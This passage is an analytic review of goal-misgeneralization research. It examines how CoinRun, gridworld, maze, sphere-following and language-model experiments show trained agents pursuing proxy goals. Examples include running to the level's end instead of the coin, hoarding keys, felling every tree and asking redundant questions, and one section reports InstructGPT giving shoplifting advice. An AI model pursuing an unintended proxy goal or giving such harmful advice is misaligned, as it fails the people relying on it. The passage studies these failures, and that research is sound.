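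An instrumentalist, who treats a goal as a tool for prediction, would also answer Rajcic and Søgaard this way. Another participant in the discussion of *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* said that a "behavioral goal" is what misgeneralizes. An observer can ascribe such a goal to a system to model its behavior accurately, and the term does not refer to any innate goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this position. They do not think the measures are misguided, but they ask people who use them to state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

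People worry about an agent with the wrong goal because it might keep pursuing that goal in situations nobody has tested. But if, as the instrumentalist replies, "it is trying to get to the right-hand end" means only that this description has predicted the agent's play so far, then whether the description holds in other situations is an empirical question, and testing a few hundred similar levels answers it only for levels like them. The attribution can still be shown to be wrong, for example if the agent gets stuck on the first level that requires a detour to the left. On levels where "go right" and "press right and jump" predict the same moves, an instrumentalist does not think there is a further fact about which of them is true.

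## Attributing a goal by what the agent still does well after the shift

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of the tasks the agent performs well in the test and the other tasks it could perform after a little more training. An observer can apply this definition without a list of candidate rules and goals. The definition doesn't depend on a reward function either, so it also applies to a language model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

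### Capabilities and consistent goals

A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there in much less time than it would take to learn the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording a language model's prompt or training a network further on a small amount of data. The model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. A model is therefore capable of the task for every goal that fits its behavior, but it may also have many capabilities that it does not exhibit. Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional and hope for a better one.

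Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting,

- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires,
- its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

The definition of Langosco and colleagues has no condition on capabilities, so the triangle that ran out of time counts as a case of goal misgeneralization. Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, it counts only if a little tuning could get the triangle there in time. Otherwise, it is a capability failure.

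The condition on capabilities is hard to check, even in the corridor. Suppose the agent starts in cell 4, the coin is in cell 2, and the agent walks to the end at cell 7. To get the coin, it would have had to move left, which it never needed to do in training, so it may not have the skill. An experimenter could train it a little more to see whether it learns quickly, but an agent can learn such a small world from scratch so fast that quick learning is little evidence that it already had the skill. The case is clearer if the agent starts in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 5, because the agent moved right and stopped at the coin throughout its training.

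Shah and colleagues spell out the tuning in only one example, a program that books flights for a user called Alice. The program looks for weights on cost, number of stops and night flights that reproduce her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce those choices equally well, and a program using them then books the expensive night flights she dislikes. Shah and colleagues call the meaning of quick tuning here a "thorny question" and simply allow anyone to set the three weights by hand. The program is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight (weights 1, 0 and 0), but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no weight for those. The millions of weights in a neural network can't be read this way, so an experimenter would have to tune the network by further training.

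### Why the agent has to stay competent

Shah and colleagues set three requirements for their examples. The model should behave well in training and badly in the new setting, it should have clear capabilities that it visibly retains in the new setting, and it should get a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. If bad behavior were enough, an observer could credit a broken agent with whatever goal its failure happened to serve. For example, the observer could say that an agent stuck in a corner has the goal of being there.

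Their main illustration is an agent that other researchers built to learn by watching others. It moves through a simulated 3D world with obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gets a reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a penalty for reaching a wrong one. In training it often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order and dropped out at a random point. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

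Shah and colleagues shifted this agent's situation in two ways. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they paired it with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next, it skillfully followed the bot around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Across 100 random seeds, it did far worse with the anti-expert than a random policy did. Its observations included its past reward, which gave it the information needed to detect the mistake.

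The very low score is evidence of competence. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1. To score much lower, an agent has to keep finding wrong spheres. But the anti-expert episodes alone do not show that the agent's goal is to follow its partner, because an agent whose goal was to visit the wrong spheres would take the same path. The episodes with the expert rule out that other goal, since the agent followed its partner to the right spheres.

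### Shields, trees and redundant questions

The sphere agent's failure turned up in a system built for another purpose. Shah and colleagues also designed some failures of their own.

*Monster Gridworld* is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points in a collision, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns nothing. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten random seeds for each length and at least 3 billion steps of training. They excluded the best and worst seed for each length and tested the others on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

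Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. Later in an episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost the same as those trained on 200, and after the monsters were gone both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

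In *Tree Gridworld* the shift comes from the agent's own growing skill. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops in a grid of 10 by 10 squares, and it keeps learning in a world that never resets. With n trees left, the probability that a new one appears is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance of a new tree growing is about 0.29 with nine trees left and 0.09 with one, but only one in a million with none, so an agent that chops the last tree will wait a very long time for another. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping served both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it was skilled, it chopped down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world it was running in, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time.

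To track the change, Shah and colleagues measured the agent's *affinity* for trees, which is 0 if it chops as much as a random policy and 1 if it chops as greedily as possible. Around the time of the crash, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. At the end of training, its affinity was near zero with up to six trees and rose sharply from seven. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth probability to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

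The third design involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt stating that the computer gives the value of an expression once it knows all the variables. The prompt included ten sample dialogues with expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for the value of each before it answered. They then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number. The model generalized correctly to one or three unknowns, but with none it tended to ask a pointless question. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, then answered 8 after the user told it. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model's goal was to question the user at least once before answering. The correct final answer suggests that its arithmetic was intact.

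They list InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, only as a possible example. It gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have included so few harmful questions that "give an informative answer" was rewarded just as well as "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model was doing what its training had rewarded. One of its developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such questions, which did not settle what the training rewarded. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also call the example speculative. The model was clearly competent, but one cannot say whether its goal was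 unintended without knowing what the training rewarded.

### Competent at what?

An agent is always competent at some task. The sphere agent is good at following its partner, but when the partner is an anti-expert, the agent is bad at visiting the spheres in the right order. If an observer decides that the agent's goal is to follow its partner, finding that it follows well adds little evidence for that goal, because the observer chose the goal to fit the behavior.

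This circularity is clearest in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which defines capability robustness as performing well on the behavioral objective, and the behavioral objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behavior. Any behavior will do reasonably well on an objective recovered from it. The post describes the optimal policy for an objective as what the agent would do if it never made mistakes. This is meant to leave room for error, but one can't identify a mistake without already knowing the objective. A reviewer complained that it is unclear what counts as performing "well".

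A formal proof can stipulate an agent's goal, which an experimenter has to infer from a trained network. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats an agent as robustly capable with respect to a particular utility function. Suppose that designers train for one utility function, U, and that another, Ũ, is observationally equivalent to it in training. Suppose also that in some further situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. An agent that is robustly capable with respect to Ũ in all situations would behave optimally throughout training, so the training could have produced it. In the further situation, it would competently optimize Ũ and do very badly by U.

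On another view, goals and capabilities overlap even inside an agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. To judge a target, such an agent has to estimate whether and how it could get there, which depends on its skills. If that estimate is wrong, the agent may pursue a bad target because of a capability failure.

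In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that a model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This defines capabilities in terms of something much like goals. Since Shah and colleagues define goals in terms of capabilities, the two accounts together seem circular at first.

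Their behavioral test for trying avoids the circularity because it does not require success. A model is trying to do a task if its output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that does not. For example, a model trying to add 23 and 34 should give a different output if 23 becomes 24, but the same output if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to reply "57" to everything will fail the first check, even though 57 is the right answer to the original problem.

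Harding and Sharadin developed this test for language models and left its equivalent for reinforcement learning agents as an open question. Experimenters could adapt it to the sphere agent fairly easily. If the agent is trying to follow its partner, its path should change when the partner takes another route, but not when the experimenter changes the correct order without changing the partner's route. The comparison between the expert and the anti-expert comes close to this test, and it supports "follow the partner" without assuming that the agent is good at following.

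But on the same account, it is doubtful that the sphere agent could have done what its designers intended. Harding and Sharadin describe a man, Kevin, who reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be shabby. His success is a coincidence and does not show that he can detect forgeries. The sphere agent's success in training may be similar, since it reached the right spheres by following a bot that visited them in the correct order. With an anti-expert, it would have to find the order itself. It failed to do so, but it was not trying to, and Harding and Sharadin discard such cases when they assess an ability, so these episodes are not evidence either way about whether it could.

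### Shared skills or quick retuning

An observer can avoid assuming a goal by looking for skills that both candidate goals require. Getting around obstacles helps an agent follow a partner or visit the spheres in the right order, and dodging monsters helps it collect apples or shields. If the agent still shows these skills, it isn't simply broken, whichever goal it has. Shah and colleagues argue this way. The table compares the capabilities they list for each example with what the intended goal would have required in the test.

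| Example | Listed capabilities | Required for the intended goal in the test | Covered by the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | collecting apples, collecting shields, dodging monsters | going for apples once the monsters are gone | yes |
| Tree Gridworld | chopping trees at a given speed | slowing down when few trees are left | yes, if the agent can vary its speed |
| Linear expressions | questioning the user, arithmetic | answering at once | yes |
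| Spheres | moving through the world, imitating another agent | finding the right order by trial and error | only the movement |
| InstructGPT | answering questions, grammar | probably declining to answer | no |

The sphere agent is the most vivid example, but the skills listed for it don't include the exploration that the intended goal required. Monster Gridworld is less vivid but better evidence, because its agents collected apples during the test.

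Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned the idea of shared skills into a measurement. They tested a model on each part of a task separately, used the results to predict how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used its skills, and compared this with how well it actually did:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score with full use of skills − random score)

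In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with a noisy instrument. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 centimeters, the model's measuring skill would allow 17, and it builds towers of 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, so a short tower did not prove that a model was bad at measuring.

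With an anti-expert, the sphere agent did worse than random, so its score for the intended goal would be negative. To calculate that score, an experimenter would have to measure separately how well the agent reaches a given sphere, remembers an order and explores. The method also assumes that the model can work out how to combine its separate skills. Everitt and colleagues checked this by reading what their models wrote, and found that the models' approach was nearly always right. The sphere agent writes no text to check, and it may be unable to combine its skills.

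The test implied by the definition itself is quick retuning. The experimenter would give the trained agent a little training on the intended goal in the test setting and see whether it learns much faster than a new agent. This test requires no assumption about the agent's current goal. But Shah and colleagues report no such test on any of their agents. The Monster Gridworld agents that behaved as intended were trained separately on longer episodes. Their success shows that a network of that design can learn the task, not that the agents trained on 25-step episodes were close to learning it. The tree-chopping agent kept learning, but it took a long time to recover, perhaps mainly because a bare grid gave it so little to learn from. The easiest test would have been to add a sample dialogue with no unknowns to Gopher's prompt.

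Even a positive result would need interpreting, since a little training can teach an agent a skill instead of revealing one it already had. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, and success after a little fine-tuning as only indirect evidence of what the old one could do. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the computation required, which seems more informative than recording only whether it can be brought out.

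Retuning might also be too lenient. An agent whose view is turned upside down may well relearn its task faster than a new agent would learn it, because everything except the orientation carries over. The agent would then, by definition, be capable of the intended task, and its failure would be a capability failure only if its behavior fit no other goal.

### What makes a task non-trivial?

The stuck agent performs the task of staying near the top of the map perfectly. Shah and colleagues would presumably call this task trivial, but they don't define "trivial".

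Attributing a goal this way requires at least excluding tasks on which every behavior gets the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard give the examples of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse in a grid where it will fall into a black hole wherever it goes. This rule does not exclude "stay near the top", because an agent that wandered off would fail at it.

A better criterion is whether an agent with no skills would do as well. An agent that does nothing stays where it is, so the stuck agent's perfect score doesn't show skill. Whether a task is trivial therefore depends on the setting. Holding a position is easy on still ground but takes skill in the windy grid that MacDermott and colleagues used. An experimenter could also pull the stuck agent down the map. If it found its way back to the top, "stay near the top" would become a serious candidate for its goal.

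Shah and colleagues used baselines of this kind in some of their experiments. In Monster Gridworld, the random agent shows how many shields an agent picks up by accident, and the agents trained on 25 steps collected more than that. Affinity for trees is measured on a scale where a random policy scores zero.

A task may pass this test and still be very simple. Random text would almost never contain a sensible question before an answer, but a two-line program could produce one every time, so Gopher's redundant questions may reflect a fixed rule about the form of a dialogue. The same doubt arises when Shah and colleagues apply their definition to image classifiers. One classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which only the wolves had snow, labeled any animal in snow a wolf, and they interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Because their definition covers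 every kind of learning system, it makes this interpretation correct, even though "its goal is to detect snow" adds nothing here to "it relies on snow".

### Between two goals

The requirement of a near-optimal score is hard to apply in Monster Gridworld. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields than the intended goal called for, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would. Shah and colleagues place these agents in the middle of a spectrum and describe their goal as "collect apples and shields".

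An observer can always find an intermediate goal that fits the results by assuming that an apple is worth one point to the agent and a shield *w* points, then choosing *w* to match how many of each the agent collected. Because *w* was chosen to produce this match, only new situations could provide evidence for the goal. If *w* is 0.5, for instance, the agent should go for a shield only when it is less than about half as far away as an apple, and an experimenter could vary the distances to check. An agent that chose between apples and shields by chance might produce the same totals without making this trade-off. Because the published results are averages over eight seeds, the same totals might also come from a group in which some agents always preferred shields and others hardly ever did.

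When behavior falls between two goals, it is more accurate to report a degree than to choose one goal, and the affinity score provides such a measure for trees. The evidence supports the claim that these agents overvalued shields once the monsters were gone, but not that shields were their goal.

An agent can also achieve one goal almost perfectly and still be drawn to something else. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model steer through small text grids to a goal square. Its accuracy fell with larger grids and more walls, so they warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability and not the lack of a goal. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of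 its wrong moves were toward the key. The direction of its errors revealed an attraction that its low error rate alone would have hidden.

An observer could also attribute the intended goal to the agent and explain its behavior by mistaken expectations. The agents trained on 25 steps had nearly always had monsters around, so they may have kept collecting shields because they expected more monsters. The sphere agent's partners in training had always known the way, so it may have expected its new partner to know it too. Ngo and colleagues describe a type of agent in which mistaken expectations and mistaken goals belong to different parts, one that predicts what will happen and another that scores the predicted outcomes. Errors in prediction lead to capability failures, and errors in scoring lead to misgeneralized goals. Better predictions would reduce the capability failures but could make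 a misgeneralized goal more harmful, because the agent would pursue it more competently.

Shah and colleagues' agents are not divided up like this, so the experimenter has to use behavior to tell the explanations apart. In the sphere world, the agent keeps following its partner despite visible penalties. This is some evidence against a mistaken expectation, but only if the agent had learned to revise its opinion of a partner. In Monster Gridworld, an agent can carry at most ten shields. If it collects them only as protection, it should stop seeking them once it has ten, whether or not it expects more monsters.

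## Experiments that move the rewarded object

Langosco and colleagues used a simpler design than Monster Gridworld. They trained agents in games where the rewarded object was always in the same place, then moved the object and watched where the agents went. In another game, they kept the same kinds of objects but changed the number of each. After the first surprising results, they ran more tests to narrow down which goal the agents were pursuing.

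### The coin in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the video game CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level and the coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. Only the coin earns a reward. The coin's fixed position was part of the standard game, so experimenters did not have to add a misleading cue.

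Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then placed the coin at random reachable locations. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it usually went past the coin to the end of the level. For comparison, they also produced a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the images the agent received.

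A missed coin is evidence about the agent's goal only if the agent could have gotten it. In the test with moved coins, Langosco and colleagues therefore counted a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, which excludes runs where the agent died on the way.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect some coins, because many of them lie on its route. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by measuring how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their trained agents missed the real coin less often than the invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. The coin therefore seems to have had a small influence on where the agents went, so the researchers' statement that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" is slightly too strong.

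Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with a different baseline. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. The baseline, a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, got it in 55.50%. Over so many levels, the gap is probably too large to be luck. The trained agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin, or it may have collected more coins because it survived longer. Armstrong and colleagues favor the second explanation. They describe a level in which the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

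The invisible coin is the better baseline for this question if the baseline agent is as skilled as the real one. When the two cases differ only in whether the coin is visible, survival can't explain the gap between them.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that did pursue the coin. Their algorithm, ACE, produced two reward functions that fit the original training, and the agent trained on the new levels with the one that corresponded to the coin. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The ordinary agent's success rate was 3.63 percentage points above the crude program's, about a fifth of the 16.20-point gap between the crude program and the coin-seeker. Because that gap is narrow, an overall success rate is weak evidence of an agent's goal. A level where the coin lies well off the usual route is much more informative than one where the agent would run into it anyway.

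### How many moved coins does it take?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2% of the training levels were randomized, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and more randomization reduced the misses further. A commenter on the first write-up, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read the graph as showing that the failure rate fell to about a third. The commenter also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as randomization increased, and suggested that the agents might have learned that running right wasn't enough before they were skilled enough to do anything else.

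It is surprising that 2% was enough, because those levels provide so little incentive to do anything other than go right. Judging by Armstrong and colleagues' results, an agent that just goes right would miss the coin in 41% of them, which is only about 0.8% of all training levels (2% × 41%).

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when a proxy goal can survive such training. Suppose that a fraction α of training levels separates the two goals and that scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training only guarantees a score within ε of the best, this agent is a possible outcome whenever

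α ≤ ε

If a fraction β of the test levels separates the goals, and an agent pursuing the proxy can lose more than C on each of them, the same agent can lose more than βC in the test. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.5 in the test.

The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training will produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents on their own grid versions of Langosco and colleagues' other two games, the corner maze and Keys and Chests. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1. With ordinary training, the agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. The failing agents still scored highly on the proxy goal in the test, which is evidence that they had not simply lost their skills.

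Shah and colleagues varied where the coin was placed in CoinRun, rather than how many coins were moved. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere. When a coin in this region was not at the very end, the agent was rewarded for stopping short of the wall or for going to the correct height, so "go to the end" no longer fit the training perfectly.

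### Through the wall

Moving the coin does not show whether the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end of the level or just going right, because both goals lead to the same place. Langosco and colleagues also tried a permeable wall, which separates the two goals. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through, but their agent kept going right in all 114 cases. If these cases were independent, the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 3%.

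This is good evidence against the goal of *being* at the wall, but weaker evidence against the goal of *touching* it. An agent that only had to touch the wall would have achieved its goal on the way through, and that goal would not determine what it did next. The agent had also never practiced stopping at the wall, because in training the level ended as soon as it took the coin. A better test would be to put a similar wall somewhere other than on the right, such as above the starting point, and see whether the agent moves toward it.

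### The critic and the policy disagree

The agent's second trained part, the *critic*, produced output suggesting that the wall was the goal after all. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains the critic to predict how much reward is still to come, alongside a policy that chooses the actions. In this agent, the two shared the layers that process the image. During training, an action becomes more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. After training, the critic has no effect on what the agent does.

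Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's prediction peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, but the policy then moved the agent through the wall and onward.

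They also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though they allow that the coin may have mattered somewhat. These maps are harder to interpret than the comparison of images, because it is often unclear whether an object raises or lowers the critic's prediction.

The designers rewarded the coin, the critic associated reward with the wall, and the policy moved the agent right. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They point out that a mismatch between critic and policy could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had correctly associated reward with the coin.

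If a goal is whatever best predicts the agent's behavior, then the agent's goal is the policy's and not the critic's, because the place the critic values most gives the wrong prediction in the permeable-wall test. Calling the critic's output a preference is also misleading, because it is a forecast of reward. The forecast was correct in training, where an agent at the end wall was about to get the coin, but it is wrong when the coin is elsewhere.

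The critic would matter again if training continued. For each step, the algorithm calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward received, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's predictions before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor, 0.999 in these experiments. Suppose the prediction falls from 9 to 6 as the agent passes through the wall and no reward arrives. Then δ = 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 9, or about −3, which counts against the action the agent has just taken. At first, further training would tend to push the policy back toward the wall, until the critic learned that there was no reward there. An observer who wants to predict how the agent will *change* therefore needs to know about the critic as well.

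### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In CoinRun, it is hard to tell a goal from a habit of pressing right. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the agent had learned to go right because this is simple to express in terms of its actions, and they gave the same explanation for one of their maze experiments. A commenter replied that finding the corner of a maze is much more complicated than always moving right.

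The agent in this experiment is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, each maze was newly generated, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in a random place, the mouse went to the corner anyway. A mouse that only pressed "up" and "right" would get stuck, because the route to the corner can lead away from it. "Reach the corner" is therefore a more convincing description of this agent's goal than "go right" was for the agent in CoinRun.

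Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly in a square region in the upper right, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16. Agents trained on wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But the researchers were somewhat surprised that the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

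### Predicting when the mouse goes for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 squares. The agent went to the cheese in some mazes and toward the corner in others, and they asked whether an observer could predict which it would do.

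They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept those with a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. They also dropped mazes where the cheese was in the training region. In 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs, the agent reached the cheese, so it would be inaccurate to say that this agent goes to the corner and ignores the cheese. That description better suits the agents trained with the cheese in a single square or a 2-by-2 region, which did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 squares.

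An observer who always predicts "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues reached 82.4% with a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

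The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The formula eliminated nearly two-fifths of the errors made by the simple guess. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the policy assigns probabilities to actions and the researchers sampled only one run in each maze.

They concluded that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". The regression shows that the agent's choice depends on the maze, but it doesn't rule out a single goal that involves a trade-off. An agent that valued both the cheese and being close to the corner, and discounted later rewards, would also prefer cheese that was few steps away and near the corner.

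The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is harder to explain this way. The mouse can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps should matter to an agent that wants to reach the cheese soon. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing the cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. But the effect of straight-line distance is their least secure result. Removing this distance lowers accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and they say they are more cautious about it than about the number of steps. When they repeated the analysis on 12 other networks, the estimated effect was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The effects of the number of steps and the distance from cheese to corner had the expected sign in all 12.

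"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" also looked inside the network to check that it was responding to the cheese. About halfway through the network, 11 channels (grids of numbers that roughly correspond to places in the image) had activity that followed the cheese's position. The experimenters replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. They then checked whether this changed the most likely action at the decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This supports the claim that the cheese's location influenced the mouse's choice.

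The evidence for a "corner" goal is less consistent. In some mazes, the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and in others it stopped short of the corner. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of the same network, removed all the walls and the cheese. The policy clearly favored the upper right only when the mouse was near the edges or corners of the area. In the middle, it had no obvious preferred direction. This counts against a goal of reaching the corner from anywhere, but an empty square is very unlike the mazes the agent was trained in, so its ability to navigate may have failed there.

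### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted Keys and Chests from an idea of Matthew Barnett's. It changes the number of objects instead of their position. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

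The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Unlike "reach the end" in CoinRun, collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for the intended goal, because an agent that never visited a chest would have received no reward. Training did not determine how much the agent would value keys it didn't need.

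A commenter on the first write-up suggested a different description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". An agent following this plan, unlike one following the original description, should go straight to the remaining chests once the keys are gone and earn the full reward, only later than necessary. The agent earned much less in the test than in training, but this comparison is fair only if it could have opened the same number of chests in both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test, so the agent could open at most three chests in either case.

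The game displays the keys the agent has collected in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. This is hard to explain as even a bad plan for opening chests, and it suggests that the agent was attracted to anything that looked like a key. An experimenter could test this by hiding the display, or by drawing a key on a wall where the agent couldn't pick it up.

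### What else could explain the CoinRun results?

Jacob Hilton, who had co-written an earlier study of a CoinRun agent's vision, commented on the write-up by jbkjr and Langosco that the agent was without doubt best described as heading for the end of the level, not for the coin. This is a convincing summary of how the agent played, but at least three explanations of that play remain possible, and each suggests a further test.

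| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a habit of moving right | Train on levels with detours to the left, keeping the coin at the end, then test on new detours | The agent still gets stuck at detours |
| The agent does not register a coin in an unusual place | Try to read the coin's position from the activity of the trained network | This works for coins at the end but not for coins elsewhere |
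| The agent is drawn to both the coin and the right-hand end | Run the same levels with the coin visible and invisible, at various distances from the usual route | The agent collects more visible coins, especially close to its route |

The detours in training matter for the habit explanation. Without them, an agent might get stuck at a detour because it never learned to turn back, even if its goal was to reach the end.

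An agent that can't recognize a coin in the middle of a level will run past it, and so will an agent that recognizes the coin but isn't pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognize a coin in a new position. If so, whether this counts as goal misgeneralization could depend on which of the two definitions is used. It would still count under Langosco and colleagues' definition, since the agent earns little reward and acts in a goal-directed way. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it would be a capability failure unless a little tuning taught the agent to find the coin.

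jbkjr and Langosco looked for evidence inside a CoinRun network and called the results "somewhat inconclusive". Hilton and his co-authors had found that, with the coin in its usual place, one feature of the network clearly detected coins. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with randomly placed coins, coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or colored ground. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but they could not tell exactly how. Hilton pointed out that the test levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed than the coin's position. He added that if the coin contributed less to the critic's prediction, either the early layers were responding to it less or the later layers were making less use of the response, and probably both.

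In Mini and colleagues' study of a maze network, distant cheese hardly affected where the mouse went, but this is probably not because the network failed to register the cheese. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* reports that a simple classifier could tell from the network's activity whether there was cheese in an empty maze. The classifier was perfect at most layers and about 90% accurate at the final one. But this agent had to learn to find the cheese because it was trained with the cheese in 25 possible places, whereas the CoinRun agent could earn its reward without ever looking for the coin.

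The maze results make a mixture of aims more plausible in CoinRun. The maze agent often left the route to the corner to get cheese, particularly when the cheese was only a few steps away. A weaker attraction of the same kind could explain why the CoinRun agent missed fewer coins than the invisible-coin baseline. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a design that could measure this attraction. They kept the walls and starting point of one maze fixed, tried the cheese in 122 positions, and recorded how well the agent did for each. Varying the coin's position in the same way in CoinRun, once with a visible coin and once with an invisible one, would show where the coin changes the agent's path.

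## Experiments that make the agent choose between two features

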